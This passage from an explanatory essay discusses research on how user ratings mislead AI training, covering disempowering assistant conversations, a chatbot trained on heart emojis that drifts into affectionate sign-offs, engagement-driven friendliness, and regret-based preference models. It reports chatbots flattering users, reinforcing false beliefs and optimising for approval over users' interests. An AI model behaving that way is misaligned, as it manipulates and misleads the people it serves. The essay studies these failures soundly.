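To see what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three types. But the share was far below average when the conversation showed that a user had already acted against their own values. In the clearest cases, users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and came back to say they regretted it, some because it hadn't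 sounded like them.

This looks like the pattern in the shopping study, in which people approved of the advice until they saw the outcome. It is weaker evidence, though, because it doesn't follow the same people from one rating to the next. The researchers' classifier also used expressions of regret to identify these cases, so the low ratings are partly to be expected. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

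Hindsight feedback corrects an error only if the outcome reveals it, so asking later wouldn't have caught every problem. When users had come to believe something false and acted on it, their conversations still got more thumbs up than average. Most of these users said they still believed it instead of expressing regret. A woman who leaves her husband because a chatbot has convinced her that he is spying on her may still believe it a year later and thank the chatbot.

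The researchers also tested whether a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers gave higher scores to disempowering ones. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. A trained scoring model therefore doesn't simply reproduce users' approval, at least when the developer also scores answers for honesty and harmlessness, but this one didn't reliably filter out disempowering answers either.

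### Misprediction, flattery and temptation

People may approve of something at first and not later without having mispredicted how it would feel. They may have enjoyed being flattered, or given in to a temptation they fully understood.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's developers trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users attach to its messages. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary version, and its tone became noticeably more cheerful. When the developers gave hearts too much weight in training, the chatbot learned to end messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as that weight rose.

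A user who gives a heart to an affectionate goodbye may just be saying that she liked the message, without forecasting anything. A developer who took the heart as evidence that the advice before it was good would be the one making the mistake. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week, with 8% higher odds for every 10 percentage points. But users can come back without being better off, and the researchers didn't ask them what they later thought of the answers.

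Flattery can still cause a forecast error. A student who hears that her weak essay is brilliant may enjoy the compliment and also wrongly expect the essay to win a prize. Her enjoyment is real however the essay does. To separate the enjoyment from the forecast, a developer could ask her at the end of the conversation how much she liked talking to the assistant and how well she expects the essay to do. The developer can check the second answer when the results come out.

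Temptation needs a different test because people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a four-week experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier and more personal for some participants, and colder and more formal for others. After every conversation, participants rated how engaging they found it, from 0 to 100.

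The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. People had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more so. They rated both about equally helpful throughout. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will approve of this friendliness in the long run.

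Attachment grew as enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a separation of "wanting" from "liking". Participants became sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions, although much of the rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The friendly versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

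These results concern a research model, but they may apply to products too. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already on the friendly side of their scale, a little over a quarter of the way to their friendliest version.

The fall from 11 points to 4 doesn't by itself show a forecast error. A participant who rated her first conversation highly may have been right about that conversation and known that the novelty would wear off. She made an error if she expected the novelty to last, and the developer made one if he trained on first impressions as though they would last. To test whether participants mispredicted, someone would have to ask them in the first week how engaging they expected to find the model in the fourth.

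If her forecast turned out to be accurate and she kept opening the app anyway, she would have a problem with temptation. Telling her how little she will enjoy it would not help, because she already knows. She might want a daily limit instead. An assistant that learned from her visits would conclude that she liked its company more and more, and her ratings after each visit would show that it was wrong.

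### Ratings as judgements of regret

Most developers can't wait for outcomes and will keep training systems with foresight feedback. Some researchers are therefore trying to describe more accurately what people do when they give it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that raters imagine how an answer will continue and compare it with what the system could have done instead, rather than just adding up what is good about the part they have seen.

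Suppose an assistant is planning a day trip to an island, and a rater compares two half-finished plans. Plan A starts with a lovely lunch but will miss the last ferry home. Plan B starts with a dull early bus ride and goes well after that. So far, A has 2 points and B has 0. A logit model that counts only the points so far predicts that the rater will prefer A 88% of the time.

Kim and colleagues score each plan by its regret, defined as the value of the best possible course of action minus the value of taking this step and continuing as the system would. The word refers here to a shortfall, not to a feeling that somebody has afterwards. If the best possible day is worth 10, the day that starts with A will be worth 6, and the day that starts with B will be worth 9, then A has a regret of 4 and B has a regret of 1. Putting the difference into the logit formula gives:

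P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 1))) = 95%

(The full version also contains a term that keeps the trained system close to the one it started from.)

The idea goes back to the 2022 paper *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. It proves that unlimited comparisons are enough to work out the best ways of behaving if people's comparisons follow regret. This isn't guaranteed if people compare only the rewards collected so far. The regret model also did better with real people's comparisons.

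Kim and colleagues turned the idea into a training method for language models and tested it on two small ones, using about 16,000 comparisons between answers written by other models. On one benchmark, which was judged by a language model and corrected for answer length, the larger model beat the reference answers 55% of the time after training with the regret method. It beat them 33% of the time after training with direct preference optimisation, a widely used method that learns directly from comparisons. Another method, which assumes people react more strongly to losses than to gains, reached 52% and did better than the regret method on a second benchmark. These results suggest that the regret method is useful for training, but they are weak evidence on whether people judge by regret, because the comparisons were synthetic and the judges were language models.

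The regret account correctly treats a rating as a judgement about the future, which matters when people mispredict what they will enjoy. But it assumes the future the rater imagines matches what the system would go on to do. Suppose the rater doesn't know about the ferry and thinks plan A leads to a perfect day. She gives it a regret of 0 instead of 4, and prefers it to B 73% of the time. A learner using the regret model would conclude that A is the better plan.

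A simulator could fix this by showing her the missed ferry before she chooses. But she would then have to imagine a night on the island with no hotel, and she might overestimate or underestimate how much she would hate it.
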